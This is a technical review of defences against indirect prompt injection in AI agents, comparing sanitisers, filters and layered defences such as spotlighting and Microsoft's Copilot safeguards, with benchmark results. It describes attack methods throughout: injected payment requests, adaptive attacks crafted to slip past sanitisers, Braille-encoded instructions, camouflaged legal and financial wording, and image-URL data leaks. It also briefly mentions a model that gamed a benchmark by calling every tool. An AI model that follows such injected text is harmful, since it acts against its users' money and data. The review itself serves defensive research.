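*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple removal methods. Segmentation removal cuts a document into pieces and drops any piece that contains an injected instruction. Extraction removal trains a model to pick out the injected text itself. With segmentation, dropping larger pieces removes more harmless text, but smaller pieces may split an instruction so that no piece looks suspicious.

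Keywords and regular expressions can also work when the unwanted text has a recognisable form. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write questions and answers about documents to train other models. The answering model often obeyed passages that looked like instructions, such as refusal templates and policy blocks. Filtering these passages out first reduced the rate of obeying them from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all the clean text. Like any signature filter, this one would miss reworded passages.

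Rennervate, introduced in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), also uses attention, but takes it from the application's own model as it responds. A trained classifier combines the attention signals to score whether each token belongs to an injection, and Rennervate averages the scores of neighbouring tokens before deleting any. Zhong and colleagues report better results than 15 other defences. But Rennervate does not work with most commercial models, a limit it shares with the detectors that read internal states. PISanitizer avoids this restriction by using a separate open model.

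SONAR, the sanitiser that Datta and colleagues propose, does take the user's request into account. It uses a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For a request *I* and a sentence *S*, SONAR calculates

*a* = *p*(*I* implies *S*) − *p*(*I* contradicts *S*)

*c* = *p*(*S* contradicts *I*)

A low *a* and a high *c* make a sentence suspicious. SONAR compares both with the averages for the same document, adds the results and selects the sentences that stand out. It also selects any sentence that reads like a command. It then spreads from these to neighbouring sentences that conflict with the request or are closely connected to a selected sentence, and deletes both the selected sentences and these neighbours. Without the spreading step, attacks that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared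 with 1.4% for the full method.

On BIPIA, SONAR reduced attack success from 32.5% to 2.0% for emails and from 83.0% to 15.0% for code. The result for code was the best of the ten defences in that comparison, but the model still did poorly on the user's own coding tasks. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence-based method suits code poorly. When they revised attacks to lower the contradiction score, at most 1.9% succeeded.

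Because SONAR compares sentences only with the rest of their document, it deletes the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out, unless the document has only one sentence. On clean text, this lowered the score for completing the user's task by about 4 percentage points on average across five models. The clean texts averaged only about two sentences, so a deletion often removed a large part of the text. The small loss suggests that the scoring, which does not measure whether answers are factually correct, was fairly lenient.

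The table compares the three methods with the most detailed results. The last two columns give the figure without the defence first.

| Method | How it locates the text | Uses the request | Attack success rate | Ordinary work, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, extended | Tagger trained on GPT-4's labels | No | 34.7% / 3.5% (AgentDojo) | 69.1% / 77.3% |
| PISanitizer | Attention of a model told to obey | No | 48% / 3% (AgentDojo) | 82% / 71% |
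| SONAR | Conflict with the request, or wording like a command | Yes | 32.5% / 2.0% (BIPIA emails) | 95.9% / 90.9% (short texts, Llama 3 8B) |

CommandSans has the best record with agents, although the two AgentDojo evaluations had different baseline figures for an undefended GPT-4o. Datta and colleagues did not test SONAR on agents that use tools. If a user asked such an agent to pay the emailed bill, SONAR would probably select both the genuine payment request and the added one, because both read like commands.

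## The task-aware sanitiser: rewriting tool output for one user request

Bhagwatkar and colleagues show the user's request to a general-purpose language model and have it rewrite every tool output for that request. The model could keep a sentence requesting payment when the user has asked to pay a bill, but remove the same sentence when the user has asked for a news summary. The method needs no training because it consists of two prompts placed between the agent and its tools. By contrast, CommandSans ignores the user's request, and SONAR uses it only to score sentences.

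### Two filters around every tool call

The first filter, the minimiser, checks what the agent sends to a tool. The second, the sanitiser, checks what comes back. Each tool call goes through five steps, where *U* is the user's request:

1. The agent picks a tool and writes the arguments *x*, such as the recipient and text of a message.
2. The minimiser reads *x*, *U* and the tool's description, and returns reduced arguments *x*′.
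3. The tool runs with *x*′ and returns an output *y*.
4. The sanitiser reads *y*, *U* and *x*′, and returns a cleaned output *y*′ in the same format.
5. The agent reads *y*′, then makes another call or answers the user.

The agent never receives *y*. The minimiser limits the damage if an injection gets through anyway. If injected text causes the agent to put the user's bank details in a message, the minimiser should remove them, because the user's task doesn't need them.

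The sanitiser is prompted to remove any injection meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task, and to leave personal data alone. It returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the original was safe, and the cleaned text. Only the cleaned text goes to the agent.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the filters on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They could not reproduce CaMeL's results, so its row gives published figures.

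| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimiser | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitiser | 67.7% | 69.2% | 0.02% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The sanitiser provides nearly all the protection. Adding the minimiser removes the last 0.02% of successful attacks but lowers benign utility by another 9 percentage points. In one case, an agent helping a user plan a trip asked a tool for the prices of four hotels. The minimiser replaced the hotels with famous ones such as the Ritz Paris, and its stated reason was a lack of information about the original hotels' quality. In another case, it replaced the names with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel". The minimiser may still be worth having where a leak would be serious, but this test cannot show that because the sanitiser already stops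 almost every attack.

The sanitiser also reduced benign utility by 15 points overall, with the biggest loss in Slack (from 92.1% to 60.3%) and the smallest at the travel agency (from 75.0% to 70.0%). Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent completed less often in at least two of three runs. They attribute seven of these to the agent's own mistakes and two to the sanitiser's deletions. This seems to understate the sanitiser's role, since the agent made fewer mistakes when it read the original text.

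Their examples of wrongful deletion both come from banking. In the first, the sanitiser flagged the December bill as unsafe, although nobody had tampered with it. In the second, the user asked the agent to update some standing orders and gave a new landlord's account number. A tool then returned the user's own account number, which the sanitiser deleted as a possible attempt to redirect money because it differed from the landlord's. The user's request caused this false alarm, since a filter without access to the request would have had no landlord's number to compare.

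Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that the sanitiser missed 0.47% of attacks on AgentDojo and raised no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the two examples. The prompt in the examples has stronger warnings about requests and instructions than the paper's main prompt, so the figures and the examples may come from different versions of the sanitiser.

On τ-bench, the suite of customer conversations, the sanitiser stopped every attack, and the agent completed more ordinary tasks with it (59.1%) than without it (51.7%). The paper doesn't explain the gain, but the result shows that rewriting doesn't always reduce utility.

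### Time and tokens

The sanitiser is faster than CaMeL, particularly under attack. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack cases with attacks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and the sanitiser took 3,348, making the sanitiser 2.5 times as fast. Without attacks, CaMeL took 839 seconds and the sanitiser took 700.

The sanitiser slows the assistant down. GPT-4o took 511 seconds to run the 97 ordinary tasks without a defence (about 5 seconds per task) and 1,697 seconds with the sanitiser (about 17 seconds per task). Under attack, the sanitiser made the whole run about 3.5 times as long. This delay matters less for an assistant that sorts email overnight than for one that a customer is waiting for.

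| Defence | Input tokens, median task | Output tokens, median task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,004 | 271 |
| Sanitiser | 1,030 | 723 |
| CaMeL | 3,643 | 585 |

The sanitiser produces extra output tokens because it has to write out each tool output again. The fall in input tokens is odd, since a second model that reads every tool output should add input, unless the count covers only the sanitiser's own calls. The claim that the method halves the input is therefore doubtful.

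### Flaws in the test suites

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that such a simple defence could reach a near-zero attack success rate only because the tests are weak. Most stock attacks use the same tags and trigger phrases, which a capable model easily recognises. In a check on the Slack cases, the sanitiser's confidence in its output was the same whether or not the text contained an attack.

AgentDojo also has the fault described earlier, where some injections overwrite information that the task needs. Under one of the stock attacks, correcting this fault removed nearly all of the sanitiser's apparent benefit to task completion. On the original suite, the agent completed 68.0% of users' tasks with the sanitiser and 60.9% without it. On the corrected suite, the figures were 72.6% and 72.2%. The sanitiser still stopped the attacks, about a third of which succeeded against the undefended agent.

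Agent Security Bench has a worse problem. After the agent plans its task and picks its tools, the test program adds the attacker's tool to the selection, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts the attack as a success if the agent uses that tool. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tool, attack success against undefended GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%, so most of the original successes depended on the test program adding the tool. With the sanitiser, the rate on the corrected suite was 2.6%.

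The suite's measure of useful work is no better, because it checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. Those tools return fixed answers whatever the agent sends them. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step.

InjecAgent does not measure useful work, so a defence that deleted everything would get a perfect score. Some of its attacks are hard to tell from ordinary content. One is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions, which appears when the user asks to read the latest email about a project. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to use their corrected version of AgentDojo, with stronger attacks, instead of InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

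### Attacks aimed at the sanitiser

The paper tests the defence against stronger attacks in three stages. The first uses a stock attack from AgentDojo. If the defence stops it, the second presents the injected request as routine, trustworthy data. If that fails too, another language model revises the attack over ten rounds, using information about the defence and feedback from earlier attempts.

They ran this test on the sanitiser and on PromptArmor, a 2025 defence that also relies on a general-purpose model. PromptArmor uses its model to check whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. Ordinary software then finds the closest match to the quotation in the original text and deletes it. The software leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so PromptArmor cannot alter a figure elsewhere in a bill, but it removes only what its model identifies and quotes.

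| Defence | Stock attack | Posing as trusted data | Revised against the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Each column counts only the additional cases in which that stage succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitiser did better because it rewrites the output from scratch and explains what it removed, so it depends less on spotting a suspicious phrase.

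The 30.0% figure covers only Slack, where undefended agents are most vulnerable to stock attacks, so the rate might be lower in an office workspace. A real attacker would also usually have less feedback, since an outsider who sends an email doesn't see the sanitiser's explanation of what it deleted. But a determined attacker could continue past ten rounds of revision.

All these attacks rely on the sanitiser being a language model that reads hostile text. In the main tests, GPT-4o was both agent and sanitiser, so wording that misled one had a good chance of misleading the other. Using Llama 3.3 70B as the sanitiser for a GPT-4o agent worked nearly as well against stock attacks (0.68% of them succeeded), but Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not try the three-stage test on that pairing.

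Having no tools gives the sanitiser one advantage over the agent. An attacker who misleads it cannot move money directly and still has to get the agent to act on the cleaned text. In one successful attack, the sanitiser removed an obviously suspicious passage but kept a second one that it treated as genuine account information. The agent then carried out the request it contained.

Rewriting can even help an attacker. Bhagwatkar and colleagues encoded a standard attack in various ways, and the sanitiser removed most versions. When they used Braille characters, it flagged them as possibly dangerous, but then translated them into English and left the English in its output. The agent followed the translated instruction and booked the wrong hotel. The tagger that Das and colleagues trained might have missed the Braille, but it could not have translated the instruction because it can only delete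 words.

### DataFilter: a model trained for the job

Another response is to train a model to do nothing except clean text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* does this with Llama-3.1-8B. Like the sanitiser, DataFilter reads the user's request *u* and the untrusted text *x*, and writes out a clean copy. Training minimises

−log *p*(*x*_clean | *u*, *x*)

so the model learns to give a high probability to the exact text that should remain.

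The training data comes from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about 19,000 of which include a text to work on. Each text appears once unchanged, to teach the model to leave harmless material alone, and three more times with an instruction from a different example inserted by one of three simple attacks. The inserted instruction goes at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random position in the rest.

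After removing an injection, early versions of the model sometimes unexpectedly made up a continuation instead of copying the remaining text, because their original training had taught them to complete text. The developers therefore cut short or removed the harmless text in 35% of the attacked training examples, which taught the model to stop where the real text stops.

A version of DataFilter trained without the user's request blocked every attack on AgentDojo, but only because it deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones that tasks needed. With the request, DataFilter kept benign utility at 79.4%, compared with 81.4% for undefended GPT-4o, and none of four stock attacks succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. This is the clearest evidence for giving a sanitiser the user's task, although the paper reports the version without the request only as a preliminary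 experiment.

DataFilter is also cheaper to run than a large model with a prompt. Its developers estimate that it adds about half a second and less than a twentieth of a cent to each AgentDojo task. But it works poorly when the user's message is long. If the message also contains tool descriptions and policies, a developer has to pick out the actual request and pass only that to the filter.

Training helped DataFilter resist attacks that address the filter itself. Its developers tested several messages that told it to stop filtering or to treat an injection as clean, and at most 1% of these attacks succeeded. A stronger attack, in which a language model repeatedly improved the text with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded in 83% of cases against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor. The successful injections often posed as a necessary step in the user's own task. If a filter keeps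 whatever is relevant to the task, an attacker can try to get an injection through by making it look relevant.

### Repeated passes and later checks

*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeats the rewrite because a single pass may fail. It looks for instructions in the incoming text that could compromise the agent, rewrites, masks or removes them, and then checks the result, repeating until the text seems clean or it reaches a limit on the number of passes. If instructions still remain, the agent stops.

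Repeating the check works best when its mistakes are independent. If each pass missed one injection in five at random, three passes would miss fewer than one in a hundred. But an injection that the checker doesn't recognise as an instruction may well get through every pass. In the worst-case analysis, a strong attacker still succeeded 15% of the time by describing a workflow instead of giving commands. Stopping the agent, like blocking a whole document, also makes deliberate disruption easy.

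*CausalArmor* (2026) runs its sanitiser only when the agent proposes a suspicious action. The sanitiser receives the user's request and the definition of the tool the agent is trying to call, so it can look for the text that led to that call. By then, the agent has already read the injection and may have decided in its reasoning to follow it. That reasoning could lead the agent back to the same action, so *CausalArmor* also hides it before the agent tries again.

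The table below compares the four methods that rewrite or delete text as it arrives. In the middle columns, the figure without the defence comes first. For PromptArmor and DataFilter, the stock-attack column gives the highest rate among four attacks.

| Method | How it cleans | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Stock attacks, AgentDojo | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitiser | A prompted model rewrites the output | 83.0% / 67.7% | 57.7% / 0.02% | 30.0% |
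| PromptArmor | A prompted model quotes the injection and software deletes it | 81.4% / 72.2% | 42.5% / 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | A trained model copies out the clean text | 81.4% / 79.4% | 42.5% / 1.2% | 83% |
| Soft Instruction De-escalation | Repeated rewriting, then a halt | | | 15% |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because they faced different attackers. PromptArmor, the only method in both of the larger adaptive tests, failed in 75.5% of cases in one and 93% in the other. DataFilter therefore probably faced the stronger of the two attackers, which might also have beaten the sanitiser more than 30.0% of the time. DataFilter clearly outperforms the prompted sanitiser on ordinary work.

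### What the user's task cannot settle

A precise request gives a sanitiser something to compare the text with, but people often leave the details to a document. In Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, the researchers built a test around this habit. They took 89 tasks for agents that work on a computer's command line and removed a necessary detail from each request. They put the detail in a file or message that the agent would naturally come across, next to an unrelated direction, such as one to create a marker file. The agent has to use the first and ignore the second. Its score is

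*T* = *U* × *R*

where *U* here is the share of tasks it completes after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks it could do with the full request, and *R* is the share of unrelated directions it ignores.

| Model, no defence | Uses the needed detail | Ignores the unrelated direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

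Mavali and colleagues then tried six defences against prompt injection. The defences made agents follow fewer of the unrelated directions, but also suppressed details that the tasks needed. The unrelated directions were harmless, so the test doesn't measure resistance to real attacks. It does show that a model can tell the two apart, since Claude Opus 4.7 did so most of the time with no filter. An agent that has explored the files and seen the errors may be better able to judge what is relevant than a filter that reads one output at a time.

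Comparing the text with the request is even less useful when the task is to follow a document. If the user asks an agent to install a program by following its setup guide, every command in the guide is relevant, including one that an attacker has added. DataFilter's stated goal is that an agent should never follow instructions in the data, which would rule out this task. A more permissive filter would need information about who wrote each step and whether that person was authorised to do so.

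The agent's purpose can fill in some of the details that a vague request leaves out. Copty and colleagues used their profile of each agent's permitted work to rewrite requests, conversation history and tool outputs before the agent read them. On their 887 examples, the agent responded correctly 85% of the time on average across the four categories, compared with 78% for DataFilter. Most of the gain came from requests outside the agent's job, where the rates were 85% and 67%. On malicious examples, both methods scored 66%. The comparison may be unfair to DataFilter, which received the agent's system prompt as its trusted instruction instead of a short user request. A model simulated the agent's responses, and no real tools ran.

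Both kinds of context depend on a trustworthy user request, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the request is entirely safe. If the user has pasted in a passage from a hostile website, the sanitiser will treat it as part of the task and may keep any tool output that agrees with it. Output cleaned for one request also may not suit the next. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the sanitiser might remove the payment instructions, and an agent that kept only the cleaned copy could not pay the bill if asked later.

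## PARSE: sanitising real financial, legal and medical documents

When a user's request doesn't specify the details, a sanitiser can still check whether a sentence is normal for its subject area. This matters most for professional documents, whose ordinary language sounds authoritative. Lawyers write that a party "shall" do something, companies report what "management directs", and clinical abstracts end with what "patients should" take. *PARSE*, by Aaditya Pai, presents a sanitiser designed to keep such language while neutralising attacks written in the same style.

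### Ordinary contracts that detectors flag

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran detectors on untampered contracts, 683 from a contract-review service and 510 from public sources.

| Detector | Service's contracts flagged | Public contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% |
| Protect AI (2024 version) | 60.6% | 42.6% |
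| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Five regular expressions | 0.3% | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2's low figures are less impressive than they look, because it also missed all five attacks that the researchers worded like contract clauses, even when given each attack on its own.

Heimann and colleagues found that most detectors' scores barely changed when test sentences used "must" instead of "shall", so "shall" was not the main cause of the false alarms. The DistilBERT and deepset detectors flagged almost any stretch of contract longer than about two dozen tokens. But the stock phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised the score of Protect AI's detector about as much as an order to ignore all previous instructions did.

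Attackers can exploit this style. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) had a model write attacks in the vocabulary of the surrounding document, such as a false investment recommendation phrased as an analyst's conclusion. A detector based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 93.8% of stock attacks but only 9.7% of these camouflaged ones. Nearly all of its wrong answers also had high confidence scores, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would not have helped.

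### PARSE step by step

PARSE needs no training. It consists of prompts to two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and works in six steps:

1. **Identify the field.** Haiku labels the document as financial, legal, medical, scientific or DevOps (the running of software systems).
2. **Score the whole document.** Haiku rates from 0 to 1 how far the document contains claims of authority, recommendations or instructions that could redirect an agent. Below 0.5, the document gets a plain paraphrase and skips the remaining steps.
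3. **Label each sentence.** Haiku marks every sentence as factual, directive or a mixture, and estimates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be an injection in a document of this field. If a sentence contains a listed phrase, such as "hereby" in a legal text, software caps its score at 0.3.
4. **Extract the facts.** In the same call, Haiku lists the facts in the factual sentences.
5. **Rewrite.** Sonnet copies sentences that score below 0.3, lightly rewrites those from 0.3 up to 0.6, and strongly neutralises the rest. Every listed fact must appear in the result.
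6. **Check.** Haiku looks for each fact in the new text. If any are missing, Sonnet tries once more with a list of them.

The fact list is meant to keep paraphrasing from losing details such as figures, which is a common fault. One company's annual report gave a division's sales for two years and split the increase between organic growth and acquisitions. A plain paraphrase kept the two causes but replaced every figure with a remark about substantial growth, so an agent could not calculate the growth rate from it.

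### The test on 122 tasks

Pai built 122 tasks on excerpts from real documents: company filings, US federal regulations, abstracts of clinical trials, abstracts of AI papers, and engineers' reports on software failures. For each excerpt, Sonnet wrote a genuine task, a wrong conclusion for the attacker to target, and a camouflaged passage arguing for that conclusion. Haiku was the agent.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility | p-value against no defence |
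|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% | |
| Plain paraphrase | 24.6% | 82.8% | 0.500 |
| Marking the document as untrusted | 18.9% | 92.6% | 0.038 |
| Repeating the task after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% | 0.048 |
| Llama Guard 4, which blocks documents | 18.9% | 64.8% | 0.004 |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% | 0.014 |

PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but its lead is small. The percentages correspond to 19 successful attacks out of 122 with PARSE and 23 with marking. The agent also completed seven fewer tasks with PARSE. An operator would pay for several extra model calls per document to stop four more attacks.

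The improvement over no defence could also be chance. The study makes seven comparisons, including two with variants of PARSE. If none of the defences worked and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one looked effective at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing 0.05 by seven, and PARSE's p-value of 0.014 is above the resulting threshold of 0.0071.

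Llama Guard 4 does meet it, although it stopped fewer attacks. The statistical test counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. Llama Guard 4's p-value corresponds to eight attacks stopped and none that succeeded only when it was in use. PARSE's p-value corresponds to 19 attacks stopped and seven that succeeded only when PARSE was in use. Those seven may be due to random variation in the agent's answers, or PARSE's rewriting may sometimes have made an attack more convincing.

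Another problem is that 59% of the documents scored below 0.5 in step 2 and received only a plain paraphrase, which showed no benefit across the whole test. Pai acknowledges this but did not keep the results of individual trials, so nobody can compare these documents with the rest.

One variant of PARSE gave every financial, legal and medical document the full treatment, including the sentence-by-sentence analysis. In those three fields, 17 attacks succeeded, compared with 11 with ordinary PARSE and 19 with no defence. If the analysis were responsible for the improvement, applying it to more documents should have helped. The numbers are small, but they make it doubtful that PARSE works for the reasons given.

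The comparison with plain paraphrasing is also uneven, because Haiku wrote the paraphrases while Sonnet, a stronger model, did PARSE's rewriting. No human checked whether the model-written tasks and attacks were realistic, and Haiku helped judge its own answers.

### Paraphrasing on synthetic and real documents

Paraphrasing began as a defence against a different kind of attack, jailbreaks that end in a string of computer-generated gibberish. Such a string works only if the model receives it almost exactly. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), paraphrasing cut the success rate of these attacks against one small model from 79% to 5%, but it also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%.

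*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) found that paraphrasing worked well against camouflaged attacks in synthetic financial, legal and general documents, even though a paraphrase might be expected to preserve these attacks because they are fluent prose. Each table cell gives the figure without paraphrasing, then the figure with it.

| Agent's model | Camouflaged attacks that succeeded | Utility |
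|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% / 4.4% | 94.4% / 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 10.0% | 75.0% / 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% / 3.3% | 72.2% / 78.3% |

These are reductions of 55% to 84%. Pai attributes them to the loss of authoritative phrasing, which the attacks depended on. Utility rose partly because Llama had refused many tasks when given the original text but stopped refusing them when given a paraphrase.

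*PARSE* attributes the later failure to real documents being longer and denser and mixing facts with authority language. Length can't explain much of the failure, because the real excerpts had at most 500 words and the synthetic documents had 200 to 400. The fields and the attacks also changed between the two studies.

In finance, paraphrasing worked about as well on real documents as on synthetic ones. With Haiku as the agent, it cut attack success from 26.7% to 6.7% on synthetic financial documents and from 33.3% to 8.3% on real ones. The overall failure came from other fields. With paraphrasing, attack success on real documents rose from 21.7% to 30.4% in medicine and from 24% to 36% for the software reports. With about 25 tasks per field, some of these differences are probably noise. The two studies are good evidence that a defence's ranking on synthetic text may not hold elsewhere, but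 they don't show which feature of real documents is responsible.

### Rewriting inside an agent: INFUSE

In both of Pai's studies, a model answered a question about a single document. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run commands, edit files and install software over many steps. Its suite has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, hidden in places such as configuration files and command output. Across 19 undefended models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

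To compare defences, they ran five models on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them.

| Defence | How it works | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Prompt hardening | The prompt says to follow only the user's task, with a reminder after every output | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Labels show which text came from outside | 25.7% |
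| Rewriting | The agent's own model restates each output as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | A guard classifier blocks suspicious output | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with a different classifier | 44.0% |

Rewriting did slightly better than the guard classifiers on average, but it made attacks more successful against GPT-4o-mini (by 2.5 percentage points) and Qwen2.5-14B (by 4.9). The rewriting model was prompted to remove commands but leave code, file paths and structured data unchanged, so an attack in a configuration file could get through. Many of the attacks were also disguised as required steps in the user's task. Even a neutral restatement such as "the audit requires an administrator account" may lead an agent to create one.

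Prompt hardening was clearly the most effective of these defences and needs no second model, but its effect on ordinary work varied widely. Under attack, it raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

The figures are approximate, because Nguyen and colleagues tested hardening, delimiters and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. The model that judged the runs also missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that people identified in a separate check. The attacks were fixed, so the results don't show how well hardening would work against attacks tailored to the hardened prompt.

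### What knowledge of the subject adds

PARSE uses its knowledge of the field mainly to leave legitimate sentences alone. In the surviving records, which cover 84 documents, legitimate sentences had an average injection score of 0.019. Those with words such as "shall" or "must" averaged 0.022, so the model evidently did not mistake ordinary authority language for an attack. The lists of permitted phrases contributed little, because they matched only 4.4% of legitimate sentences. Pai credits the prompt, which names the field, but did not test a version without the field name, so Haiku might have recognised regulations anyway.

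The scores were less reliable for attacks. Sentences from the attack passages averaged 0.406, and only 42.2% reached the 0.6 needed for strong rewriting.

A more demanding use of subject knowledge is to check whether a claim is justified. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) observe in *MPIB*, a test suite for medical prompt injections, that an attack in clinical language resembles a legitimate recommendation. Such an attack is hard to detect from its style, but a doctor could see that the recommendation doesn't fit the patient.

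*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) builds a defence on this. A model separates a patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment in the record supports the system's first answer, a model checks every judgment against the findings and medical knowledge. The software deletes the unsupported judgments and leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and the system then decides again.

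On medical exam questions, this cut the attack success rate from 21.7–60.9%, depending on the system, to 3.7–7.4%. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. The models already had the knowledge needed to reject the injections. When a system had followed an injection, the same model rejected the injected text 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it separately.

Exam questions suit this method because they usually contain the findings needed for the answer. On MPIB, where the attacks are in retrieved medical documents and the answers are free text, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 26.5–33.3% to 12.4–19.9%. A forged test result might also be harder to catch than a false recommendation, because the method uses findings as evidence.

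A general-purpose model can apply some knowledge of contracts without a special pipeline. Heimann and colleagues prompted Haiku to look for text planted to manipulate an automated reader, and had the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 review whatever Haiku flagged. Together, the two models caught 90% of the planted review instructions and raised no false alarms on the service's 683 contracts, for less than a sixth of the cost of having Opus read everything. Flagging leaves the contract's wording intact, but someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged clause.

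### What rewriting costs

PARSE makes three to five model calls per document and costs about one cent per document, or $100 for 10,000. Like CommandSans, it doesn't use the user's request, so each document needs cleaning only once. This is cheap for a library of regulations, but the model calls add a delay when an email has just arrived.

The loss of wording may matter more. The agent completed six fewer of the 122 tasks with PARSE than with no defence, even with the fact check. A list of facts may also miss a change from "shall" to "should", which could turn a legal duty into advice. A lawyer would need to check the original before relying on any rewritten clause.

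Attackers could also exploit the fact check, because if the model records an attacker's claim as a fact, the later steps work to preserve it. Pai points out this weakness and notes that an attacker could also write in a less directive style to get only the plain paraphrase, but tested neither. Results from Zhang and colleagues, who defined injection by a source's authority, suggest the first risk is serious. They tested a sanitiser that removes instructions conflicting with the user's request. It reduced the success rate of attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue from 15.0% to 2.4%, but attacks that made false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 18.6%.

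The same failure could happen with the emailed bill. If the added sentence says that the company's account number has changed, PARSE may well list the new number as a fact and make sure it reaches the agent.

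## Microsoft's layered defence: what surrounds an input filter

If a false account number gets past a sanitiser, the application can still refuse to pay an unfamiliar account, or ask the user first. Microsoft relies on later safeguards like these in its Copilot assistants. In its July 2025 post *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, the company writes that it does not count on blocking every injection and tries to design its systems so that a successful one does not harm customers.

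The post distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but calls deterministic detection of injections an open research problem.

| Layer | What it does | Type | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model not to follow instructions in outside text | Probabilistic | The model obeys the operator over the text |
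| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Probabilistic | The model notices the marks and acts on them |
| Prompt Shields | A detector classifies incoming text, and the application blocks what it flags | Probabilistic | New attacks resemble those in the training data |
| Access controls | Keep labelled files away from the assistant | Deterministic | Someone has labelled the right files |
| Blocks on leaks | Close known routes by which data can leave | Deterministic | Microsoft knows the route |
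| User consent | Leaves the last step, such as sending an email, to the user | Depends on the user | The user reads before approving |

Blocking leaks works because an attacker who gets an assistant to read private files still has to get the contents out. For example, injected text can make the model add an image to its answer, with the user's data in the image's web address. The user's browser then requests the image from the attacker's server, which gives the attacker the data without the user clicking anything. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this leak, Microsoft blocked it and related routes, such as certain untrusted links.

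Such a block works no matter how the attacker words the injection, but only on routes that someone has found. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis discovered that a specially written web address could make Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent and leak data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

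At its Build conference in 2025, Microsoft announced spotlighting as an addition to Prompt Shields. Since July 2026, it has also checked incoming email for prompt injections on some business plans, and it quarantines messages when the detector is highly confident (Microsoft, 2026). A false alarm could keep a legitimate email from both the recipient and the assistant.

### Marking untrusted text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) introduced spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which describes three ways to mark a text. With each, the system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. The table shows what each method does to the words "please pay" and how often attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, summarised documents.

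| Variant | What the model receives | Attack success rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | << please pay >> | About half the undefended rate | An attacker who knows the marks can write a false closing mark |
| Datamarking | please^pay | 3.1% | Text without spaces gets no marks |
| Encoding (base64) | cGxlYXNlIHBheQ== | 0% | Weaker models decode it badly |

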